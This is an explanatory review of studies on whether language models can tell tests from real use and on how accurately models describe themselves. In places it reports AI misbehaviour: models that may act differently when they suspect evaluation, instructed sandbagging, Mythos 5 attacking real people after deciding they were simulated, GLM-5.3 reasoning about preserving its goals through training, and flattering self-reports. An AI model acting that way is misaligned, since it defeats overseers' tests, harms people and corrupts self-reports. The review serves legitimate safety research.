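Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. It matters because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could pass every safety test and still misbehave in use. Asking the model whether it is being tested is awkward because, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a question such as "Does this look like a test?" is itself a sign of a test. Researchers can instead give an ordinary model some prompts from tests and some from real users, then look for a difference in its activations, without having to implant anything in the model first.

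### A direction made from paired prompts

To build a probe, researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ only in who the model is supposedly talking to. One prompt includes the words "You are talking to a real user:" and its partner "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The researchers run both through the model, record the activation $a_\ell$ at the last token in layer $\ell$, and average the differences. With 16 pairs, this gives

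$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left[a_\ell(x_i^+) - a_\ell(x_i^-)\right],$$

where $x_i^+$ is the prompt with the real user and $x_i^-$ the one with the evaluator. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the task, largely cancels out. The researchers then scale $v_\ell$ to a length of 1 and call the result $\hat{v}_\ell$. The score of a new prompt $x$ is $a_\ell(x) \cdot \hat{v}_\ell$. A high score puts the prompt closer to ordinary use, and a low score puts it closer to a test.

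Nguyen and colleagues used a similar method on Llama 3.3 70B. Their most useful pairs contained a question about whether the model was aware of being evaluated and differed only in the answer, yes or no. On 400 prompts from tests and ordinary use, the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.60 for one that counted special characters. The probe also classified most prompts from three of four existing deception tests as test-like, which suggests that the model represents those tests as artificial.

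Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 15 models in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They reported that the signal grew steadily with model size, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. But they measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranked prompts backwards counted as a success. They also left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied similar probes to prompts from the same source in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Among their 36 model variants, a Llama model with one billion weights had the highest score, 0.86.

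### What probes read and what models write

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the readings of such probes with what the models wrote, using six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They took ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and test prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a supermarket manager whose boss wants to blame a closure on the safety of the area, although the real reason is money.

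The researchers tested the probes on ten samples of 100 prompts from each source. In every model, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5. But the results depended heavily on the layer. Several layers scored below 0.5, especially in the OLMo models, and in Nemotron, the largest model, the probe worked only in the first few layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged Nemotron's scores over all the tokens of a prompt, the middle and later layers had an AUROC of about 0.3, which means they usually ranked test prompts as closer to ordinary use than real conversations. An observer who did not already know which prompts were tests would have drawn the opposite conclusion about what the model believed.

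The models themselves hardly ever mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues collected three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks someone is evaluating it). The share of outputs scoring above 0 ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron to 6.1% for the larger version of OLMo.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions to the rating model. Under the strict instructions, GPT-5.4 had to choose the lower score when in doubt. With looser instructions and a scale from 0 to 100, it gave positive scores to 57–67% of the outputs from post-trained OLMo models. The strict ratings seem more accurate. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs, drawn from four models, that scored 0 on the strict scale and at least 75 on the loose one. Only four of these outputs mentioned an evaluation. Most of the others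 discussed how to play the assigned role, for example how a manager should word an explanation to a customer.

Heidari and colleagues then checked whether the prompts that a probe rated as most test-like were the ones where the model mentioned a test. The absolute rank correlation between the two scores was below 0.19 in every model and at every layer they used.

That figure makes the relationship look weaker than it may be, because so few outputs mentioned a test. Suppose that a share $p$ of outputs has a rating above 0 and that the probe separates these outputs from the rest with an AUROC of $A$. If all ratings above 0 count alike, the rank correlation is

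$$\rho = (2A - 1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 5%, even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only 0.38. The highest correlation in the study was 0.188, in the larger Qwen model, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 if the relationship ran in the expected direction.

The comparison with random directions is therefore more informative. In the larger Qwen model, the best random direction reached 0.134. In four of the six models, random directions did better than the probe. The probes could distinguish between sources of prompts, but there is little evidence that they could predict when a model would mention a test.

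This does not show that the models were hiding what they knew, because a model can recognise a test and have no reason to say so. The comparison also used only MASK prompts, which all come from a test. If a model recognised them all equally well, there would be no differences in recognition for the probe's score to predict. Another possibility is that the probe measures something other than the model's belief.

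### The same distinction across training stages

Heidari and colleagues also examined two sizes of OLMo 3 at four stages of training. Probes could already separate test prompts from real conversations after pretraining. They did clearly better after supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and their performance changed little after that. The probe directions from the three post-trained stages were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, but their similarity to the direction from the pretrained model was only 0.72 in the smaller OLMo and 0.83 in the larger one.

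Outputs that scored above 0 for stated awareness also became more common.

| Stage of training | OLMo 3, 7 billion weights | OLMo 3, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised finetuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Training on preferences | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Training to reason | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Heidari and colleagues cite a separate study of OLMo 3 by Bharadwaj and Kirk, in which stated awareness rose with supervised finetuning, fell with preference training and rose again with reinforcement learning. Only the smaller of the two models fits that pattern.

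The result from the pretrained models suggests that ordinary text is enough to teach a model the difference between these two kinds of prompt. It is weaker evidence about belief, because a pretrained model has not yet learned to be an assistant with users and evaluators of its own, and it could separate the prompts by the elaborate role-play instructions in one group. The improvement after supervised finetuning is also ambiguous. The model may have become more aware of tests, but this stage also teaches it the conversation format, so it may instead have become better at processing the prompts that researchers used to look for awareness.

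### What steering changes

A probe that separates prompts may pick up information that the model never uses. To find out, researchers can *steer* the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations while it runs. Heidari and colleagues changed each activation $a$ in one layer to

$$a' = a + \alpha\, m_\ell\, \hat{v}_\ell,$$

where $m_\ell$ is the average length of the activations in that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Because $\hat{v}_\ell$ points towards "real user", a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "evaluator". At $\alpha = -1$, the added vector is as long as a typical activation, so this is a large disturbance.

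They steered four of the six models. Pushing towards "evaluator" raised the average rating of stated awareness (on the 0 to 3 scale) by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller OLMo and 0.2 in the larger one. Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and often produced nothing. Pushing towards "real user" had no consistent effect, unsurprisingly, since the ratings were already close to zero.

Nayan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they steered three models at a single layer, the effect was tiny. One of the three was Qwen3-8B, which showed the largest effect in the other study.

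However, the two studies measured different things. Heidari and colleagues measured how much a model talked about tests. Nayan and colleagues showed the model transcripts of conversations, asked whether each was an evaluation, and calculated an AUROC from its answers. Steering changed this AUROC by at most 0.017. If steering makes a model more inclined to see a test everywhere, the model will mention tests more often but rank the transcripts in the same order, so its AUROC will not change. Both results could therefore be correct for the same model.

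In a further experiment, Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers at once, which made it more inclined to call any conversation an evaluation. The share it labeled as evaluations rose from 79% to 85% for real evaluations and from 67% to 83% for ordinary conversations. The AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.55 because the model now gave nearly the same answer to everything. A random vector of the same strength left the AUROC almost unchanged. When they steered in the opposite direction, however, a random vector lowered it to 0.61, about as much as the real vector did, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

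Talking about tests is also different from acting on a belief about them. Steering the same Llama model towards "evaluation" raised its compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, whereas telling 35 models that a grader would assess the response lowered their average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. These opposite effects could mean that steering does not simply make a model believe it is being tested. But telling models that the situation was real also lowered compliance, to 12.2%, so compliance may be a poor guide to which situation a model believes it is in.

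Nguyen and colleagues tried to steer a model out of deliberately underperforming. An instruction to do badly lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of this loss, whereas adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model was not using the representation the probe had found. That seems likely, because a model given an explicit instruction to do badly can follow it without detecting whether it is being tested. Steering with sparse autoencoder features recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22%, so even a partial recovery is weak evidence that a model's belief has changed.

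The best evidence for a link with behaviour comes from the model that researchers had trained to add type hints only under evaluation. Hua and three colleagues found a direction in its activations that controlled this behaviour, using the same 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues later borrowed. The researchers knew that a belief about testing affected what that model did. Without such a link, a model may talk more about tests simply because adding a direction derived from the word "evaluator" makes it more likely to mention evaluation, much as strengthening a Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. Heidari and colleagues also report no steering with random directions, so their results do not show how much of the increase depended on this direction.

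### A belief about tests or the style of a benchmark

Benchmark questions often have a standard layout, with lettered options or a short mathematical story, and real users seldom write that way. Devbunova (2026) tested whether a probe might detect only this layout in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and four groups of about 1,000 prompts:

- benchmark questions in their usual layout
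- ordinary requests from real users
- the same kind of ordinary requests, which another model had rewritten as benchmark questions
- opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like casual conversation

Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, using only the benchmark questions and ordinary requests, matched for length. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four groups, so that layout no longer indicated whether a prompt came from a test. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

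| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual lines from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100% |

The usual probe had evidently learned the layout of the requests. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, barely affected the probe.

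The second probe may have learned something just as superficial, despite its apparent success. Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four groups it was trained on. The casual lines are small talk from the first turn of a dialogue exercise, which gives a model little reason to suspect a test. A probe that labels all of them as evaluation has probably learned to recognise the collection they come from. Both probes also classified every prompt from two well-known sets of harmful requests as ordinary use, although researchers use those sets to test safety.

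Heidari and colleagues avoid part of this problem by building their probes from pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic. But style can also affect the results when researchers score a probe, and they scored theirs on MASK and WildChat, which, as they acknowledge, differ in all three respects. The control with random directions shows that an arbitrary direction would not separate the two sources, but the probe's direction might still also respond to, say, formal instructions. The controls by Nguyen and colleagues rule out length and special characters as explanations, but not layout as a whole.

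Nayan and colleagues come closest to combining the two controls. They built probes from paired prompts for ten Gemma models and scored the probes on Devbunova's four groups. The best layers reached an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75, so some information about a prompt's source seems to remain when layout is no longer a reliable guide. However, the average over all layers was close to 0.5 in most models, and picking the best of 25 or more layers will produce a fairly high score even when the signal is weak.

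Nayan and colleagues' other evidence against the layout explanation is less convincing. They trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B to separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, then added the same text to every prompt. In one version, the added text stated that the model was being tested in a simulated conversation. The model's accuracy at identifying evaluations fell from 58% to 43%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.99. They conclude that the model's representation survived even though its answers got worse. But the original wording was still there below the added text, so a probe that detected style would have kept working too. A model that believed the added text should also have treated every prompt as a test, so a probe that still separated the two groups almost perfectly was more likely detecting where the prompts came from.

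A probe that responds to layout may still be right about the model's belief, because the model may itself use layout to decide whether it is in a test, as a person might on seeing a page of multiple-choice questions. Nayan and colleagues asked the models directly about Devbunova's prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Devbunova had probed, labelled nearly all the ordinary requests in benchmark layout as evaluations, and the usual probe gave the same answer for 94.5% of them. The probe was therefore wrong about the true source of most of these prompts, but it mostly agreed with the model's own answers.

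All of these studies label a prompt by where it came from, so their results cannot distinguish a faulty probe from an accurate reading of a mistaken model. A better control would keep a benchmark question word for word and add believable evidence that a student has pasted it from homework. If the model then changed its answer about whether it was being tested, a matching change in the probe's score would mean the probe was tracking the model's belief, while an unchanged score would mean it was tracking the prompt's layout. The reverse case would need tests that look like ordinary work but contain clues only a careful reader would notice.

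### Awareness in the newest models

Recent commercial models suspect tests far more often than the open models in these experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

This is strong evidence that the thought readily occurs to the model, but it does not show how well the model can tell tests from real use. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100%. In an earlier study from the institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a research assistant in an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They analysed the models' tendency to distinguish evaluation from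 deployment separately from their ability to do so. To judge Mythos 5.2's ability, we would also need to know how often it suspects a test when real people are using it.

Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for cases where a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with access to readings of the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test with a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

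The 96% and 43% figures come from different tests, the second with a stricter criterion, so the gap between them does not measure how often Mythos 5.2 ignores its suspicion. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. The readings are also limited as evidence of belief because an investigator who sees the whole transcript may find the connection in the text and then read it into the internal states.

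A model's written statements about its situation are also an unreliable standard for checking a probe. During a test by the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

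The model may have believed while it was working that the people were simulated, then judged the matter differently when someone asked. Or it may have produced a convenient justification that had little to do with what it believed. A good probe of the model's activations at the moment it chose to attack could help decide between these explanations. Because the model had just written that the people were simulated, researchers would first have to show that the probe detected the belief rather than the words.

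Such cases also do not fit neatly into "test" or "real use". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet, so their actions in the test had real consequences. A probe that only distinguishes "test" from "real use" could correctly detect a model's belief that it was being tested but miss the more important belief that its actions could not harm anyone outside the test.

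### A belief built from common clues

A model infers from the prompt whether it is being tested, so this belief need not be as weak as a belief about a rarely stated fact. The model can learn what tests are like in general from exams, benchmark questions and discussions of AI testing, which are all common in text, and the prompt supplies clues about whether it is in one.

A model's belief about whether it is being tested is also easier to study than its belief about who developed it, because the right answer changes from one prompt to the next. The developer is the same in every conversation, so researchers would have to retrain or mislead the model to compare its activations when it believes the true answer with its activations when it believes another. For testing, they can write as many examples of both situations as they like and run them through the same weights. They still have to guess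 what the model believes about each example, but they can vary one clue at a time and see which ones affect the probe.

Rarity can still matter if a model knows little about a certain kind of test. Heidari and colleagues cite Deckenbach and colleagues, who finetuned models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then gave safer answers on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test. The documents may have taught the models to recognise tests or encouraged safe behaviour more generally. Probing the models before and after this training could help show which.

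Nearly all the probe results come from single prompts, so they may not carry over to long tasks. Nguyen and colleagues note that telling benchmark entries from user queries is much simpler than the situations that worry safety researchers most, such as long programming tasks with a hidden opportunity to misbehave. In such a task, clues like a nonexistent company name, a password left in an obvious place and a file with an unlikely date may be pages apart. Each clue might be common in text, but the model would have to combine them, and probes can fail on statements that require more reasoning than their training examples did. The model's belief that it is being tested may also form only partway through the task, so a probe applied only to the opening prompt would miss it.

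## What models say about themselves, and how accurate it is

Models don't always describe themselves reliably, so researchers sometimes need a probe to learn what a model believes about itself. Researchers can check some self-descriptions directly, such as which company made the model or when its training text ends. To check what a model says about its tendencies, they first have to measure its behaviour.

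### Models that give another model's name

Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, once appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it and gave a user who wanted technical details a link to OpenAI's developer site. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists several such cases. Google's Bard, asked in Chinese, claimed to be a Baidu product and still said so when the user switched to English. GPT-4 sometimes identified itself as GPT-3.

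Li and colleagues asked 27 models questions such as "Who are you?" and found that seven of them (25.93%) were confused about their identity. They attribute the errors to hallucination rather than to companies relabelling other companies' models, because versions of the same model usually produce similar distributions of outputs, and the outputs of the confused models differed clearly from those of other models. They suggest that pretraining text mentions many AI systems, and that a model can misidentify itself as one of them if later training does not teach it which one it is.

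The comparison makes outright relabelling unlikely, but a company could still have trained its own model on conversations with ChatGPT. Such a model could learn to say "I am ChatGPT" even if most of its output differed from ChatGPT's. The error rate is also a poor guide to current models, and iFlytek had corrected Spark's answers by the time of the study.

In many products, a model can read its name in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, questioned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash through OpenAI's and Google's programming interfaces, where a system prompt is optional. When asked which version of Claude they were, both models answered Claude 2.0.

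That question presupposed a false identity, so the models may just have followed its premise. In a second, less leading test, Lehr and colleagues put one line in the system prompt identifying the model. They then asked it to write one of two model names after each word in a list of words for oneself ("I", "mine") and for others ("they", "theirs"). When the line correctly identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, the model matched "GPT" with the words for itself, and the rival's name with the words for others, at least 98% of the time. This fell to 6% when the line identified GPT-4o as Gemini, and to 0.1% when the line identified it as Claude. Gemini 2.0 Flash adopted the Claude identity almost as fully, but adopted the ChatGPT identity only partly.

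The assigned identity also affected other judgements. Lehr and colleagues asked the models to rate job candidates who had praised one AI system and dismissed another, and to rate software built on one system or the other. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave higher ratings to the option that matched the identity in their prompt.

Lehr and colleagues argue that this was more than role play, because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed the results. However, a model can follow that instruction while still playing its assigned character, so role play remains a plausible explanation. Either way, one line in the prompt had more influence than whatever the weights contained about the model's identity. Slocum and colleagues found that an ordinary truth probe classified claims from a persuasive prompt as true, so such a probe might also have classified "I am Claude" as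 true in these conversations.

### The date on which the training text ends

A model's pretraining text is unlikely to include the model's knowledge cutoff, because developers usually announce the date after they have collected the text. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models for their cutoffs and compared the answers with the developers' published dates. Of the 23 models with a published date, 17 gave an earlier date and six gave the same date.

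The researchers also estimated each cutoff independently, using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. One asked who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They then used a statistical method to find the dates when a model's answers suddenly got worse. Grok-4 did well on events up to late 2024, which fits its developer's published cutoff of November 2024, but the cutoff the model gave was about a year earlier.

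gpt-oss-120b gave its training cutoff as September 2021, although OpenAI gives it as July 2024 and the model's accuracy dropped only for events after September 2023. The smaller gpt-oss model also answered September 2021, which is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The likeliest source is the large amount of text in which ChatGPT states its own cutoff. A small underestimate would be unsurprising, because people keep writing about events for years, so training text covers the last months before a cutoff only thinly. Developers may also train models to be cautious about how recent their knowledge is. Neither of these explanations fits gpt-oss-120b very well, given how early a date it named.

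All four Llama models in the comparison gave the date that Meta had published. Meta may have included that date in the models' post-training or prompts, in which case they could answer correctly without any insight into their own training.

### Fifty true passages against ten thousand false ones

A hypothetical example shows how text about an older model can cause this kind of error. Suppose that a new model's pretraining text contains 10,000 passages in which an assistant gives an older model's name as its own, and 50 in which it gives the new model's name. The new name's share is

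$$\frac{50}{10{,}000 + 50} \approx 0.5\%.$$

A model that reproduced these proportions would identify itself correctly about once in 200 attempts. Without the 10,000 passages, the same 50 would be the only evidence, and the model would probably give the right name most of the time.

Doubling the true passages from 50 to 100, or removing half of the false ones, would raise the true share to about 1%. To reach 50% by only adding true passages, the developer would need 9,950 more than the original 50. Post-training can probably correct the answer with far fewer examples, because it comes last and uses conversations like those in which people will ask the question.

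If the training text contained nothing about the model's identity, the model would probably give vague or varied answers. That it repeats one outdated name or date suggests that rival statements in the text are the cause. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same 50 true passages and removing the older model's statements about itself from only one copy's training text. If that copy named itself correctly before post-training and the other did not, the rival statements would be responsible.

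### One year in the verbs and another in the answers

A model can also pick up a date that no document states. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave pretrained models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and looked at the next word. A past tense ("was") suggests that the model treats 1960 as over. For each year $y$, they added up the probabilities of the past-tense words "was" and "were", and separately those of "is", "are" and "will". The model's implied current year is the first one for which

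$$P_y(\text{past}) < P_y(\text{present or future}).$$

Across 13 pretrained models, the estimated year differed from the data cutoff by about ten months on average. An earlier method, based on how well a model predicts text from different periods, was off by 2.7 years.

Direct questions gave much worse results. After pretraining, the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 switched tense at 2023, the year its data ended. But when van Adrichem and colleagues had it complete sentences such as "The year is", its answers averaged 2011 and varied widely between prompts. Years around 2010 were the most common in its pretraining text, so frequent mentions of other years may again have outweighed the correct one.

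After supervised finetuning on example conversations, the model gave the year as 2023 in response to every prompt, and its average confidence rose from 6% to 60%. When the researchers removed every finetuning example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model still settled on a single year, but it was 2021. When they added 200 to all the years in the data, it answered 2223. Finetuning therefore taught the model to give a consistent answer, and the years in the data largely determined which one.

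None of this changed the verb tenses much. The model trained on the shifted years still switched tense around 2022. In another experiment, a model trained with system prompts that stated a target year repeated the year correctly for 94.6% of 351 targets, but its verb tenses matched the target only 1.7% of the time. Among the newer models tested, the largest Qwen model matched the tense most often, at 53%, and stated the year correctly every time.

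van Adrichem and colleagues also looked inside the larger OLMo 2 model. They found a single direction in the activations at the last token of the year that controlled the tense. Replacing its value with the value from a sentence about another year changed the verb to suit that other year. For direct questions about the current year, they found no mechanism that was consistent across different wordings.

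These results suggest that an observer can read a fact from a model even if the training text never states it. But the implied year may not be a belief that the model holds about itself. Counting how often each year appeared with each tense in OLMo 2's training text gave similar dates, so word frequencies can produce such dates without any belief. The verb test also measures which year the model treats as the present, which is close to its cutoff but not the same thing.

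### Predictions of a model's own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* tests whether models can predict what they will do, rather than whether they know facts a developer can look up, such as identity and dates. Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations on topics such as flattery, discrimination, cheating for reward and lying under pressure. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Testing each frontier model both with and without reasoning gave twelve entries in all.

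Each evaluation covers many situations. In the flattery evaluation, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user disagreed. They then asked the model to estimate these rates, and calculated the correlation between the estimated and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell in exact proportion to the measured rates. A model that gave the same estimate for every subject scored 0, even if that estimate was close to the true average.

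| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's estimate about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' estimates about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
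| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the estimates, but asking the model about itself did not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. Each model's estimates fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves.

This result would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of a model's behaviour was its own. If $c$ is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows, and $r$ is the correlation with other models' average behaviour, the model-specific share is

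$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2.$$

For example, the share is about 56% when $c = 0.9$ and $r = 0.6$. It was only 4% for the capability evaluation, where most models find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for tests of whether models follow company policy in long tasks. The failure to predict behaviour is more informative in the policy tests. However, the models saw only the start of each task, and it is hard to predict from that how a long interaction will go.

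The models may have known a little about themselves. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' behaviour, the estimates based on the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. This could also be because the model read the items differently from the other models. The frontier models' plain self-reports were no more accurate than those of the smaller models, though the margin of error doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

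In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models clearly gave lower estimates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. The difference was 15 percentage points when they had only a description and nine points when they saw the items. Models raised their estimates when the question was about their own ability, so this wasn't just a habit of giving low numbers.

The bias can hide information that a model has. One evaluation tests whether models will use a dangerous tool under pressure. When asked about themselves, models mostly denied that they would, and their estimates had a correlation of only 0.06 with their behaviour, even when they were given the exact test items. Their estimates about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.43 with that behaviour, so the models had information about which situations were risky but did not use it in estimates about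 themselves.

### Introspection on smaller questions

Earlier work had found better self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and eight colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict simple properties of their own responses, such as the second character of their answer to a given prompt. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour, but the first model still predicted itself better than the second one did. It also continued to predict itself accurately after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. The result did not extend to more complex tasks.

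In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and four colleagues trained models to describe their own internal workings, such as what a feature represents or which words in a prompt influenced the output. They used results from existing interpretability methods as the correct answers for training. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the different model was more capable.

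These tasks differ enough from the nine evaluations that all three results could be right. The earlier studies trained models for the task, while the figures in the table come from models without that training. The questions also differ in scope. To predict the second character of one answer, a model can start working out the answer and then report on it. A rate such as "how often I give in when users disagree about law" depends on many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the model contains that rate. The model may have the tendency without representing its strength.

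Blandfort and Pawar tested part of this explanation by training four models on records of their own behaviour. Models trained to predict their answers to single prompts got better at that, but no better at predicting their general tendencies. Models trained on rates learned to report them, but the training also changed how they behaved. For example, if a model learns to report that it gives in to 30% of objections, but the training reduces the rate to 20%, its report is no longer accurate.

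Binder and colleagues treated the first model's advantage as a sign that it has privileged access to itself. Blandfort and Pawar consider the behaviour of other models a stronger control, because a second model trained on a limited set of records may simply have had too little data. Applying their control to Binder's tasks would help settle the disagreement.

### Unprompted reasoning about training

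Models also write about their training when nobody has asked. In standard behavioural tests, the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its outputs might become training data, according to *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming. In some cases, the model considered that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The prompts did not mention training or future models.

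Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. They worry that a model with bad goals could use it to keep those goals by behaving well during training. In their examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting.

The beliefs involved in this reasoning could differ in accuracy. The belief that training reinforces rewarded actions is broadly true, and people have written a great deal about it. The belief that a particular conversation is part of training depends on the situation, and it was probably false here because the transcripts came from tests of a finished model. The model's belief that its goals match those of its developers is about its own dispositions, and the transcripts cannot confirm it.

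Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models had learned to reason at length about what earns a reward. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes filtering details of training environments, tests and oversight out of pretraining text, which assumes that models learn such details by reading about them. Both could be true, since models could learn the details from text and then learn to use them because doing so is rewarded. Comparing the model with the previous version, GLM-5.2, could help separate the two explanations. According to TechNode (2026), the two versions share a base model, and the developer, Z.ai, attributes the newer one's improvements to post-training. If GLM-5.2 never reasons in this way, differences in pretraining text cannot explain why the newer version does.

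Longer reasoning does not necessarily make a model's beliefs clearer. OpenAI found that after extensive reinforcement learning, one of its models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about its tests and rewards that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. A model can also recognise its situation but draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, when tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, it may recognise that it is being tested but conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

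### What a wrong answer leaves open

A model may have correct information about itself even when it answers wrongly. The pretrained OLMo 2 model stated years around 2011, but its verb tenses pointed to 2023. Anyone relying on the stated years would have underestimated how much the model had learned about when its training text ended. Models similarly store some facts that they cannot recall.

A model may answer questions about its own behaviour wrongly because it has no specific belief about that behaviour. If it has only a general picture of AI assistants, even a perfect probe would detect that picture and reveal little about this particular model. Better tools would not help, and more text about AI assistants would help only if it described what sets this model apart. When people asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, many of the active features were for AI in general, which is consistent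 with this possibility but does not confirm it.

A correct answer is also weak evidence of a stored belief. GPT-4o identified itself correctly when its prompt supplied its name, but it gave a rival's name just as readily when the prompt supplied that instead.

Unreliable self-descriptions also make it harder to build probes. If researchers used them as labels, the probe would learn the model's flattering bias and could then score well by reproducing the model's denials. Measured behaviour is a safer standard, but a model can behave in a certain way without believing that it does.

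Researchers could look for beliefs that models hold but do not express by combining a truth probe with Blandfort and Pawar's measurements. They could give a model pairs of statements such as "I give in to users more often on law than on physics" and the reverse, choosing subjects on which models differ. They would then compare the probe's readings with the model's measured behaviour, with its own answers, and with readings for the same statements about AI agents in general. If the readings about the model itself predicted its behaviour best, the model would probably contain more information about itself than its answers express. If they only matched the readings about AI agents in general, the model would more likely be applying a common theory of AI assistants to itself, internally as well as in its answers.
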